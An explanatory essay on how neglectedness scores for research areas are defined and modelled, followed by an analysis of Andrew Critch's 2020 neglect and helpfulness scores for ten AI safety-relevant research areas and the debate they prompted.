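# Scoring How Neglected Research Areas Are

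## What a neglectedness score measures

A neglectedness score measures how little others are doing in a research area. It is one of the numbers that researchers choosing a topic and funders choosing where to give use to compare areas that have little in common, so they can judge where one more person or dollar would do the most good. The reasoning is that a newcomer tends to achieve more where few people have already worked.

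Many of these scores apply to research areas. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses that term for topics on which groups of people already work and write up results, not for directions someone would like the work to take. This definition keeps a list of areas concrete, since existing areas have people, papers and budgets to count. But a topic nobody has taken up cannot get a score, however neglected it is.

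Four other terms recur, and they can be illustrated by a volunteer with one free evening a week. The volunteer's town has a food bank with forty helpers and a scheme with two drivers that takes elderly people to evening clinics. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, so that nobody in town went hungry or nobody missed an appointment. Tractability is how much progress a given increase in resources would bring, such as how many fewer appointments people would miss if the number of drivers doubled. Neglectedness is how little people are already doing, so the driving scheme, with two drivers to the food bank's forty helpers, is more neglected. Marginal value is the good that one extra evening would do, given the people already helping. A forty-first helper at the food bank may shorten the queue by a few minutes, while a third driver may get four people to a doctor.

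Writers often conflate neglectedness with marginal value, which is what a volunteer wants to know. *Effective Altruism*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, warns readers against taking neglectedness to mean that nobody else is working on a problem, and defines it as the good that one additional person would do. But an area can have almost no researchers and still offer a newcomer no chance to do good. There is no good reason for anyone to work on perpetual motion machines, the essay's own example of an intractable project, even though few people do.

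### Where the criteria came from

The practice of judging causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability developed in philanthropy. In 2012 GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, began choosing causes systematically because it had concluded that most foundations choose theirs "from the heart". The project later became Open Philanthropy, whose *Strategic Cause Selection* contains the project's first list of signs of a good cause. One sign was a shortage of other strong funders. Another, which pointed the opposite way, was that a cause's existing funders were getting excellent results, since this meant there was probably room for more. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) described a search for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", which is close to the present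 trio. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, then turned the criteria into quantities, working with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits Coefficient Giving with the original version and calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability".

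Emily Oehlsen (2024), writing as Open Philanthropy's managing director, describes the criteria in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for use where a direct estimate is too difficult or error-prone. On this view, being neglected does not in itself count in an area's favor. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) reports that the funder now weights importance much more heavily relative to the other two criteria than it did a decade ago, and that it will enter a crowded area if the problem is important enough.

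### Diminishing returns and the logarithmic model

Neglectedness bears on marginal value because each additional unit of resources tends to achieve less than the one before. The usual explanation for these diminishing returns is that people take the best opportunities first. Oehlsen illustrates this with a funder who wants to save children's lives and can pay for malaria treatment in sub-Saharan Africa or childhood cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, and a year's course of preventive drugs costs between $5 and $6.50 per child. The funder therefore starts with malaria, funds the cheapest opportunities there first, and continues until the next dollar would save no more lives on malaria than on cancer. No existing philanthropy is rich enough to reach that point, but the example shows that the choice should depend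 on the effect of the next dollar, which may be far from the average effect of the dollars before it.

To put numbers on the decline, scorers commonly assume a logarithmic curve. Let R be the resources that people have committed to an area, V the good that results, and a a constant that belongs to the area:

V = a log R

With natural logarithms, the slope of this curve is a/R, which is roughly the good that one more unit of resources adds. Each doubling of R adds the same amount of good, whether the area grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If two areas have the same a, but one has 200 full-time researchers and the other has 20, a newcomer adds about a/200 to the first and a/20 to the second, ten times as much.

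The 80,000 Hours framework fits this formula. It multiplies three ratios: good done per share of the problem solved, share solved per proportional increase in resources, and proportional increase in resources per extra person or dollar. The last is 1/R, since one person adds 5 percent to a group of 20 and 0.5 percent to a group of 200. The first two multiply to give a. Because the intermediate terms cancel, the product of all three equals marginal value whatever shape the returns take. The logarithm adds the empirical claim that a stays the same as the area grows. Without that claim, anyone who learned that an area had doubled in size would have to re-estimate its tractability.

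The tenfold advantage assumes logarithmic returns, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute has worked out when that assumption should hold. He treats an area as a collection of many separate problems, each with a difficulty and a benefit. The difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems bring no more benefit on average than easier ones, and no single discovery is far more valuable than all the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they will find about as many that take 10 to 100 units of work as take 100 to 1,000. Both batches yield about the same benefit, but the second takes ten times as much work, so each tenfold increase in work adds about the same benefit.

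The order in which researchers work on problems matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt gets a similar curve if they always choose the problem with the best ratio of benefit to cost, and a somewhat flatter one if they know nothing and spread their effort evenly over all open problems. One spreadsheet models the second case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. Marginal value falls by a factor of 1.4 between the 1,000th and the 2,000th unit of work, compared with a factor of 2 on a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

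The Global Priorities Project has a separate argument for areas with one central problem instead of a hundred small ones, which applies when nobody knows how much work the problem will take. Suppose it might take anything from 1 to 10,000 person-years, and that each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. Going from 10 person-years to 100 then adds a 25 percent chance of solving it for 90 person-years of work, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds the same chance for 900. Failure so far rules out the easy possibilities and makes success somewhere in the remaining range more likely. With the project's formula for this correction, one more person-year has a 1.4 percent chance of success after 10 fruitless years and a 0.2 percent chance after 100, so the advantage of the less crowded problem shrinks from tenfold to a little under sevenfold. The argument doesn't apply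 where planners can estimate the resources needed in advance, as they could for giving every child a laptop.

There is some evidence that whole fields behave roughly this way. Cotton-Barratt recounts that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though running out of easy targets may be only part of the reason. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the number of all contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is an uncertain measure of progress, but the result is a problem for neglectedness scores because the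 areas that score highest are often young, and Cotton-Barratt's own theory also breaks down at the very start of a field.

Funders do not always assume a logarithm either. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Open Philanthropy treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, yet in 2021 modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve on which marginal value falls much more slowly, in proportion to R raised to the power 0.375. The choice of curve makes a large difference to how much a small area gains from being small:

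| Marginal value is proportional to | Advantage of an area with a tenth of the resources | Advantage of an area with a hundredth of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1/R (logarithmic returns) | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1/√R (square-root returns) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1/R^0.375 (the GiveWell model) | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |

All three curves rank the smaller area higher when everything else is equal, but their rankings can differ when it is also less important or less tractable. If an area has a hundredth of the resources but is fifty times worse on importance and tractability combined, it still ranks higher on the logarithmic curve but ranks lower on the GiveWell curve.

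Whatever the shape of the curve, everything else is often unequal, because people may have stayed out of an area after correctly judging that there was little to gain there. In the model, R is then small because a is small. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglectedness as a good proxy only where others neglect an area for bad reasons. Its example of a doubtful case is research on preventing the causes of ageing, which has very few dedicated institutes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Its example of a bad reason is indifference. If most people undervalue the interests of future generations, someone who does value them can expect to find good opportunities still open.

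### Inputs and shortfalls

The logarithmic model uses an input-based score of neglectedness, which depends only on the money or people already committed to an area, measured against zero. Other scorers compare how far an area has come with how far it needs to go, which makes their scores shortfall-based. Critch scored ten areas of AI research this way, judging whether technical progress had been adequate.

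The two kinds of score can rank the same pair of areas in opposite order. Imagine that 1,000 engineers study the safety of driverless lorries. When the lorries go on sale in five years, the engineers will have answered perhaps a fifth of the questions that regulators need answered. Ten other people study the faults of an old navigation chip that a few hundred ships still carry, and they expect to finish this year. The chip is a hundred times more neglected than the lorries by an input-based score, but by a shortfall-based score the lorries are badly neglected and the chip is not neglected at all.

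Both scores are correct. The input-based score measures how much an eleventh person would enlarge the chip group, which is 10 percent. It omits the fact that hardly any useful work remains on the chip, which the importance and tractability scores have to cover, so anyone who reads it alone will send the next engineer to the wrong place. A shortfall-based score already includes a judgement about need. This makes it more informative when read alone but more troublesome in a formula, because multiplying it by importance may count the need for the work twice. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as one reason for replacing the informal version of the three criteria with exact definitions.

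The funders who devised the criteria were less strict about the difference. On an older page, *Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving asks whether parts of a cause "receive little support relative to their importance", and in practice it often compares money with harm. By its figures, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives about a hundred times as much research funding. An input-based score would rate tuberculosis a hundred times more neglected, but the gap in funding per death is about twelvefold. Oehlsen makes the same kind of comparison for lead poisoning, on which philanthropists spend about 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost. The figure is around a hundred times higher for malaria and tuberculosis, and at least a thousand times higher for cancer. These ratios account for the size of a problem without requiring anyone to decide how much work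 would be enough, but, as Oehlsen points out, they don't show how hard progress would be.

An outsider can check an input-based score by counting again, although even a count takes some judgement. Her estimate of $10–15 million a year for lead covers only what she calls "relevant" spending, which typically leaves out private investment and basic research on how lead does its damage. To check a shortfall-based score, the outsider would have to know how much progress the scorer thought necessary, and by when. An input-based score changes when people or money arrive or leave, whereas a shortfall-based score can change when the timetable does. If the lorries in the example went on sale two years early, the shortfall would grow immediately, even with the same 1,000 engineers at work.

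## Ten AI research areas scored for 2015, 2020 and 2030

On 19 November 2020, Critch published scores for ten areas of AI research on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on AI safety. He wrote for students and established researchers who were thinking of changing areas to contribute to existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction.

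The scores grew out of a longer report that Critch had worked on for two years. That report, *ARCHES* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), examines 29 research directions for their potential benefit to existential safety, and gives a motivating scenario and possible harmful side effects for each. It describes its assessment method as highly rudimentary and does not rank the directions. For the post, Critch scored existing research areas. He left out intent alignment, the study of how to get an AI system to try to do what its user wants, because he found too little public technical writing on it to criticize.

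Each area has three kinds of score, all out of ten. Helpfulness to existential safety depends on what a contribution to the area would probably lead to, including uses that make the world less safe. Educational value is how much more effective learning the area would make a researcher who cares about existential safety. Neglect is how far the area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. He warns that neglect does not measure whether a topic has enough "buzz", although buzz can predict progress because it draws people in.

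He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and gave essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement. He admits this is unusual and might seem rude, but he hoped to start a discussion in which people deferred to one another less. He states no rule for telling a 5 from a 6. The 2020 neglect scores describe the time when he was writing, the 2015 scores are retrospective, and the 2030 scores are forecasts. Later counts of papers and people can test those forecasts.

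| Research area | What researchers in it study | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How to keep AI systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Basic definitions and theorems about agents and how they decide | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several AI agents learn, by trial and reward, to compete or cooperate | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
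| Preference learning | How AI systems can learn what people want well enough to act on it | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimization | How to stop an AI system from causing unintended harm while it does a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines, usually physical robots, behave together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | How to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
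| Fairness | How to make the decisions of learning systems fair, under various definitions | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |

Most of the helpfulness scores follow from Critch's view of how technical research could reduce the risk. He expects social and political pressure over the next 10 to 30 years for AI technology to meet demands such as being fair or not causing human extinction. Starting early on the techniques for meeting such a demand makes it harder to refuse, because a company can more easily dismiss it as impossible if the techniques are ten years of research away than if they are one year away. Interpretability and accountability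 score 8 because they would help people outside a company judge what its systems do. Robustness and preference learning score 1 because he expects companies to use them mostly to release products sooner.

He listed the areas by social complexity, starting with those whose simplest case involves no people and ending with accountability, which involves many people and many AI systems. He thought the problems the areas address roughly increased in importance and neglect in the same order. Helpfulness scores rise along the list. They average 2 for the three areas with no people in the simplest case, 4.75 for the four with one person and one system, and 6.5 for the two with many people and one system, and accountability scores 8. The corresponding averages for neglect in 2020 are 5, 4, 4 and 7, which show little trend. A problem can be neglected even when many people work in its area, and some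 of his reasons for individual scores suggest that he meant this.

### Reasons for the neglect scores

Commercial incentives explain the low scores for robustness and preference learning. A company can't sell an AI product that fails whenever conditions change, so the technology industry has a strong incentive to pay for robustness research. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer. Critch concludes that neither area is likely to become neglected, and forecasts 2030 scores of 1 for robustness and 0 for preference learning.

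His 2015 scores for the two areas are harder to explain, because he gives both a 5 but writes that robustness has never been particularly neglected in the history of automation and that preference learning has not been neglected in recent years. The scores probably describe the two areas only within reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding it for success, while these remarks cover the whole economy. He notes that robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, and that applying preference learning there was fairly new because few people had worked on the method.

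He also expects commercial incentive to transform interpretability, but later. In 2020 he considered the area fairly neglected relative to its value. He forecast that its neglect score would fall from 6 to 2 over the following decade, as many companies found that they could not develop their products much further without understanding their own systems. These commercial applications would not be his favorites, he adds, and he might lose enthusiasm if all the work served commercial or military aims.

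His main reason for the multi-agent reinforcement learning and fairness scores is the areas' growing popularity. Multi-agent work had "picked up a lot" since 2015, and he expected it to keep growing because agents that train against one another give each other increasingly hard problems to learn from. The fairness score fell from 7 to 3 in five years amid what he calls a lot of excitement. Popularity of this kind looks close to the buzz that his definition excludes. It is reasonable evidence for a forecast, since popularity now can produce progress later, but weaker evidence for the 2020 scores, which should depend on what researchers had already achieved.

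Both areas also include work that is more neglected than the overall score suggests. Critch gives fairness a 3 but describes research on fairness in the service of society-wide safety as quite neglected. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a 0 for 2030, which by his definition means the area will have made all the progress it needs. Yet he doubts the field will become more civic-minded. The work he thinks most likely to help, on getting separately trained agents to cooperate while they compete, could remain a small part of a very large field, and someone who avoided the whole area because of the 0 might miss it.

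Agent foundations has the highest neglect score at every date because so few people work on it. Critch estimates that about half of the world's progress in the area came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit with a small staff working on it. MIRI had grown since 2015, but academic work had not grown much, and he did not expect it to. Most of the other work he singles out came from one group at Duke University and another at Cornell. As a former MIRI research fellow, Critch knows the area well, but he also has a stake in it. His list of its best recent work includes two of his own papers, and he flags the conflict of interest for both. Accountability has the next highest score in 2020, and it also has very little technical work. He gives it the lowest educational value of the ten areas, 3 out of 10, because an undeveloped area offers a newcomer less to learn.

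The score for side-effect minimization falls by only one point per interval because companies face little legal pressure to solve its hardest part. A court can fine a company whose delivery robot blocks a fire exit, but nobody is clearly to blame when two companies' robots jam a street because each keeps dodging the other. Critch expects developers to deal with harms that have one responsible party, since they must in order to sell their products legally, and to give too little attention to harms that arise between systems. He considers the latter the more important source of damage to society.

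Computational social choice is the only area for which he describes a rising need. Its researchers study topics such as voting rules and how residents can divide a public budget. He expected it to become more necessary and more popular over ten years, as technology companies came under pressure to make decisions on behalf of whole societies. He calls the area significantly more mature than interpretability or fairness, yet he scores it 5 for neglect in 2020 and fairness only 3. The higher score makes sense because a mature area may still fall far short of what he thinks society will require of it.

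That leaves human-robot interaction, for which he offers a second, lower set of scores to readers who care about an area's absolute size.

### A decline in every area

The mean neglect score falls from 6.5 in 2015 to 4.6 in 2020 and a forecast 2.8 in 2030. The forecast decline is slower, at 1.8 points over ten years compared with 1.9 points over the previous five. Each of the ten areas falls by at least one point in each interval. Preference learning and fairness fall the most between 2015 and 2020, by four points each. The largest forecast falls between 2020 and 2030 are in interpretability, from 6 to 2, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, from 4 to 0.

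The neglect scores fall in all ten areas even as AI grows more powerful. Whether this is surprising depends on what the scores assume about need, which Critch does not specify. He may mean a fixed amount of progress that each area must eventually make. Researchers rarely lose what they have learned, so under this definition no score could rise, and only the speed of each decline is informative. Alternatively, he may mean the progress needed by each date, given the AI systems in use by then. Scores could then rise whenever the systems advanced faster than the research, so a decline in all ten areas would be an optimistic forecast.

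His forecast that computational social choice will fall from 5 in 2020 to 4 in 2030 could describe either slow or fast growth in the area, depending on how much the need grows. Suppose the score is the missing share of the progress needed, so that a 5 means the area has achieved 50 units out of 100. If the need stays fixed, the area reaches a 4 by achieving 60 units, which is 20 percent growth in ten years. If the need doubles to 200 units, the area must achieve 120, which is 140 percent growth. If the need doubles and the area grows by only 50 percent, it achieves 75 units out of 200 and its score rises to more than 6. Critch writes that the area is far from ready for demands of "ever-increasing speed and scale", which suggests that the need is growing.

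The choice of date also matters to anyone using the scores. A student who picked an area in 2020 would do most of her work later, under conditions closer to the forecasts. If interpretability's score falls from 6 to 2 in a straight line, its average neglect over the decade is 4, compared with 6 for accountability and 7.5 for agent foundations. Interpretability was more neglected than computational social choice in 2020, but its average over the decade is slightly lower, at 4 against 4.5.

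### Combining neglect with helpfulness

Critch never combines his columns into a total. He gives some advice in words, calling interpretability a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move", for example, but he leaves it to readers to decide how much neglect should count against helpfulness. The obvious way to combine them, given how 80,000 Hours multiplies its factors, is to multiply:

| Research area | Neglect 2020 | Helpfulness × neglect, 2020 | Helpfulness × neglect, 2030 |
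|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 7 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 6 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice | 5 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 24 | 21 |
| Human-robot interaction | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Side-effect minimization | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

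Agent foundations, the most neglected area, drops to joint fourth, and accountability replaces it at the top. Human-robot interaction and fairness each move up. By 2030 interpretability has fallen from second to joint fifth, although its helpfulness has not changed. For someone planning a whole decade's work, using the average neglect scores gives interpretability 32 and computational social choice 31.5, so interpretability's comfortable 2020 lead shrinks to half a point.

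Multiplying Critch's scores like this makes sense only if an 8 stands for twice as much as a 4, and he doesn't claim that it does. A forecast of 0 makes an area's product 0, however helpful the area might be. There is no column for tractability, though helpfulness may include some of it. The product also risks double counting, as does any formula that includes a score based on a shortfall.

The ranking also changes if a reader counts educational value. Agent foundations has the highest educational value of the ten areas, at 8. Adding educational value to helpfulness before multiplying by neglect returns agent foundations to first place with 88, ahead of interpretability with 84 and accountability with 77. This method is hard to defend, because what a researcher learns from an area doesn't obviously depend on how neglected it is. But it is no more arbitrary than ignoring educational value,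 which is a third of the scoring scheme.

The lowest ranks depend less on the method. Preference learning comes last and robustness second to last by either method, so a critic would have to dispute the scores themselves to change those ranks.

### The debate over the scores

Most of the researchers who replied under the post argued about the helpfulness scores rather than the neglect scores. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose definition of intent alignment Critch had adopted, objected to robustness's helpfulness score of 1. He thought Critch was assuming that companies release a system once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better research would bring the release forward without making the released system any more reliable. But companies might release a system when its reliability and speed together are good enough. Research that made reliability easier to achieve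 would then lead them to release systems that were somewhat slower and more reliable.

Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming a fixed level, because he believed that real decisions about release depend mostly on reliability. He added that robustness was of "high educational value" to people who care about existential risk. In the post, he had called its educational value moderate and given it a 4, which suggests that his scores matched his opinions only loosely.

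Christiano also defended alignment research as a whole, which Critch had called generally unhelpful to existential safety. He argued that the results could be very bad if AI systems much more competent than people try to do things nobody wants, and that better alignment techniques make this less likely. He thought that once individual systems do what their users want, companies and governments could use them through existing institutions, including markets and democracies. He asked which remaining risks would need technical research. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial. He thought this was necessary to bring existential risk below 3 percent or 1 percent.

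Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, challenged the low scores for preference learning and robustness. He argued that most public demands on AI companies will be for systems with some loosely worded property, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, a developer has to work out which behavior has the property, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training step uses methods very close to preference learning, and the last step is robustness. Shah expected the combination to work within a decade for goals such as ensuring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. If he is right, the two areas with the lowest helpfulness scores are among the best ways to meet the demands that Critch wants researchers to anticipate.

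Shah's argument would raise robustness's score much more than preference learning's. If a reader raised both helpfulness scores from 1 to 8, robustness's overall 2020 score would rise from 3 to 24, level with agent foundations. Preference learning would reach only 8, because its neglect score is 1. To recommend preference learning, a reader would also have to show that companies' own research leaves important gaps. Shah did think Critch was overrating how reliable commercial incentives were compared with governance. But Shah had himself put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at only 10 percent without special efforts by people concerned about the long-term future, largely because the incentives were strong. He allowed that he and Critch might agree about the incentives, in which case, he wrote, the main difference was that he was much more optimistic about how well governance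 would turn out by default.

A commenter named Sammy Martin asked why anyone should rely entirely on aligning individual systems when research on how multiple systems interact was relatively neglected. Christiano answered that he wasn't recommending that, but wanted to understand why Critch considered the multi-system research much more important "even before considering neglectedness".

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy separated the problem of aligning one AI system with one user from that of aligning all AI systems with society as a whole. If people fail at the first problem, AI serves nobody. If they solve it but fail at the second, a small group could use its AI to gain absolute power. In her view, which problem deserves more work depends on how fast each will progress by default, how hard each is, whether progress on one must wait for progress on the other, and how bad a small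 group's absolute power would be for everyone else.

Critch's 2030 column is a rough guess at default progress, but he has no column for difficulty or for dependence between areas. Two commenters gave reasons to think dependence matters. Nisan suggested that some methods in computational social choice might first need individually aligned systems, such as an AI that could help two people draft a contract within rules set by a third. William_S expected both fairness and computational social choice to need preference learning, because people's views of what is fair probably have no simple formula. He could accept that industry would make the necessary progress anyway. If it did not, preference learning, which is ranked last, would hold back two areas ranked above it.

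Critch replied to Kosoy by pointing to a follow-up post from March 2021, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, with stories in which interactions among many people and AI systems lead to human extinction. He wrote that such failures made up most of the probability he gave to extinction from advanced AI. This explains why he considers the social problem so important, but not how hard it is or how much of it can be solved before the individual one.

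Two other replies questioned the premise that public demands on AI companies need support from technical research. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the records are inadequate. He argued that governments could apply the same rules to AI companies without new research. He therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch had, and ranked corrigibility higher. Corrigibility, the study of AI systems that let people correct them, was not among the ten areas. Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but he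 valued early regulation and fairness research for starting a process that others could improve.

In a later review, a forum moderator who posts as Raemon noted that the table does not distinguish areas that do little good from areas that do both good and harm. The 3 for agent foundations surprised him until he read the explanation. Critch considers the area key to AI safety because people will hand over decisions to AI systems a vast number of times. To be even 55 percent sure that a million such decisions will all avoid catastrophe, one must be about 99.99994 percent sure of each, which requires a very good understanding of how agents decide. But the same understanding could help advertisers control public opinion, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system hostile to human survival.

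A researcher who chooses her applications carefully could therefore expect to score higher than 3. Critch says this too, and recommends applying the results to interpretability, fairness, computational social choice and accountability. If the researcher judged her own work to be worth a 6, the product for 2020 would double to 48, the same as for interpretability. When work does more harm than good, neglect is welcome, so multiplying by it gives the wrong answer. The table cannot show where this applies, because its scale runs from 0 to 10 and excludes negative scores.

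Martin also raised the difficulty of deciding where one area ends and another begins. He was studying how learning agents behave under different voting rules, which counts as multi-agent reinforcement learning because of the agents and as computational social choice because of the voting. His project would score 8 for 2020 under one heading and 35 under the other.

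## Human-robot interaction: absolute size and founder effects

Critch found the neglect of human-robot interaction "uniquely difficult" to score. By 2020 the area was established and lively, and not especially small next to the others in his table. But he hoped that all of AI research would eventually move into it, and it had hardly started compared with the size he hoped it would reach. He scored its neglect at 5 for 2015, 4 for 2020 and 3 for 2030. Some readers care about neglect because they want a strong founder effect, the lasting influence that early contributors have on a field's questions, methods and norms. He told those readers to discount his scores, and said he would have given 4, 3 and 2 by their standard.

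Critch hoped that work on human-robot interaction would change how AI researchers think. People who design robots for other people have to keep thinking about human desires and weaknesses, and he thought the world would be better off if most AI researchers had to do the same. He believed the field could make this change within 20 to 30 years, possibly with help from commercial incentives. He put the chance at more than 1 percent if another 100 researchers made it their goal.

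A score of 4 looks far too low for a goal that large. If all AI researchers should work on human-robot interaction and only one in twenty did, the area would lack 95 percent of the people it needs. The published score is closer to a compromise, with 3 points for the area as it stood and one more for the hoped-for migration.

The discount lowers human-robot interaction slightly in the 2020 ranking, from a tie for sixth with multi-agent reinforcement learning to a tie for seventh with robustness and fairness. In the 2015 ranking, the area drops from a four-way tie for seventh to last place. If a reader multiplies neglect by helpfulness, the area's 2020 product falls from 24 to 18, which moves it from joint fourth to joint sixth.

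These comparisons are a little unfair, because Critch offers the second set of scores for only one area. He considers computational social choice fairly mature, and a reader looking for a founder effect might want to discount its score too. He describes accountability's core of technical work as very small and the area as highly neglected relative to where he would like it to be, so it scores high by either standard and would need no discount.

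### Equal shortfalls in areas of different sizes

Suppose area A has 5,000 researchers and needs 50,000, while area B has 20 and needs 200. Each has a tenth of the people it needs, so a score based on the missing share rates them equally. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the number of researchers does equal good in either area, one more researcher does 250 times as much good in B.

That advantage shrinks quickly as people join B. If 100 people join each area, A grows by 2 percent and B becomes six times as large. The hundred who join B do about 90 times as much good as the hundred who join A, but the next person to join B does only about 42 times as much good as the next to join A. The advantage also depends on the returns curve. With the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used to model GiveWell's returns, even the first newcomer to B does only about eight times as much good as the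 first newcomer to A.

If a doubling of A does 250 times as much good as a doubling of B, the difference vanishes and one more person is worth the same in either. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because A also needs 250 times as many people as B, presumably because its problem is much bigger. Let K be the number of people an area needs, R the number it has, and c a constant. If the good done per doubling is proportional to K, the value of one more person is proportional to

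c × K/R

which depends only on the share of the need that the area has met. A shortfall-based score then ranks areas correctly without any help from a separate importance score. If the good per doubling has nothing to do with K, absolute size is the better guide.

### How early contributors shape a field

The logarithmic model doesn't include founder effects. It counts what a newcomer adds to the work already done, whereas a founder effect comes from changing what other people do later.

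Suppose twenty researchers start studying robots that lift frail patients out of bed. One writes the first survey of open problems, and doctoral students pick their topics from it. Another defines a safe lift as one without a fall, which leaves out whether the patient was frightened. A third publishes the first benchmark, which measures how long each lift takes, so later groups compete on speed because reviewers can compare them that way. The twenty also train the next generation's teachers and settle whether researchers normally report failed trials. Ten years later, 2,000 people work in the area. A newcomer who thinks the benchmark should include fear would have to persuade hundreds of them to give up comparing new results with old ones.

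*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a similar process across fields. Early entrants bet on the methods that work best on the problems they face. Later scientists adopt the field's questions, methods, data and standards of evaluation, and their choices grow more conservative. Eventually, people can show that they belong to the field only by working on its core ideas.

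### Evidence that early entrants have lasting influence

Citations are the easiest form of influence to measure. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, tested a model in which authors tend to cite papers that already have many citations. The first papers on a topic get cited because there is little else to cite, and their lead then compounds. Let t be a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. The model predicts that the paper will have, on average,

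r × (t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1)

citations. Here r sets how easily a paper with no citations gets its first, and α describes how quickly highly cited papers become rare. Newman fitted both numbers to 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, published over ten years, and got 6.38 for r and 2.28 for α. With those values, a paper a tenth of the way through the sequence should have about 32 citations and one halfway through should have fewer than 5.

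The real counts were similarly lopsided. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the next tenth 26, and the most recent tenth 0.08. Being first can matter even more for a single paper. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compares the original paper on scale-free networks, in which a few points have most of the connections, with 692 later papers on the subject. The original had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the papers predicts.

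Newman found no such advantage for early papers on adult neural stem cells, apparently because the topic developed within an established field instead of starting a new one. The same could happen to accountability in machine learning. If its researchers take their problems and standards from machine learning as a whole, the first to work on it will have little chance to shape either.

Citations also can't show whether early papers deserved their lead. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, separated the effect of a head start from that of quality, though with AI agents instead of scientists. Each agent saw the titles and abstracts of 114 economics articles, along with the number of earlier agents who had chosen each one, and decided which to read in full. Chupilkin added five fake selections to the counts of randomly chosen articles.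 Later agents chose those articles 60 percent of the time and the others 14.45 percent of the time.

Five false selections have a large effect in communities of ten agents. In a companion experiment, each community had 100 agents and all counts started at zero. When an article gained a lead of ten percentage points among the first ten agents for reasons other than its general popularity, its lead among the rest was only about three points. The overall ranking closely matched that of agents who saw no counts. So an arbitrary head start can matter a great deal, but shared judgements of quality decided most of the outcome when no head start was planted.

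A founder effect also has to survive the field's growth. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and found that the most-cited papers become harder to displace as fields grow:

| Papers published in the field per year | Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work |
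|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The results suggest that a newcomer can redirect a small field more easily than a large one, and that work that is in the canon when a field becomes large is likely to stay there. But large fields also tend to be old. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that researchers in a young field may try many directions until they find a productive canon, which then helps the field grow. Chu and Evans find an effect of size beyond that of time, but cannot rule out other causes.

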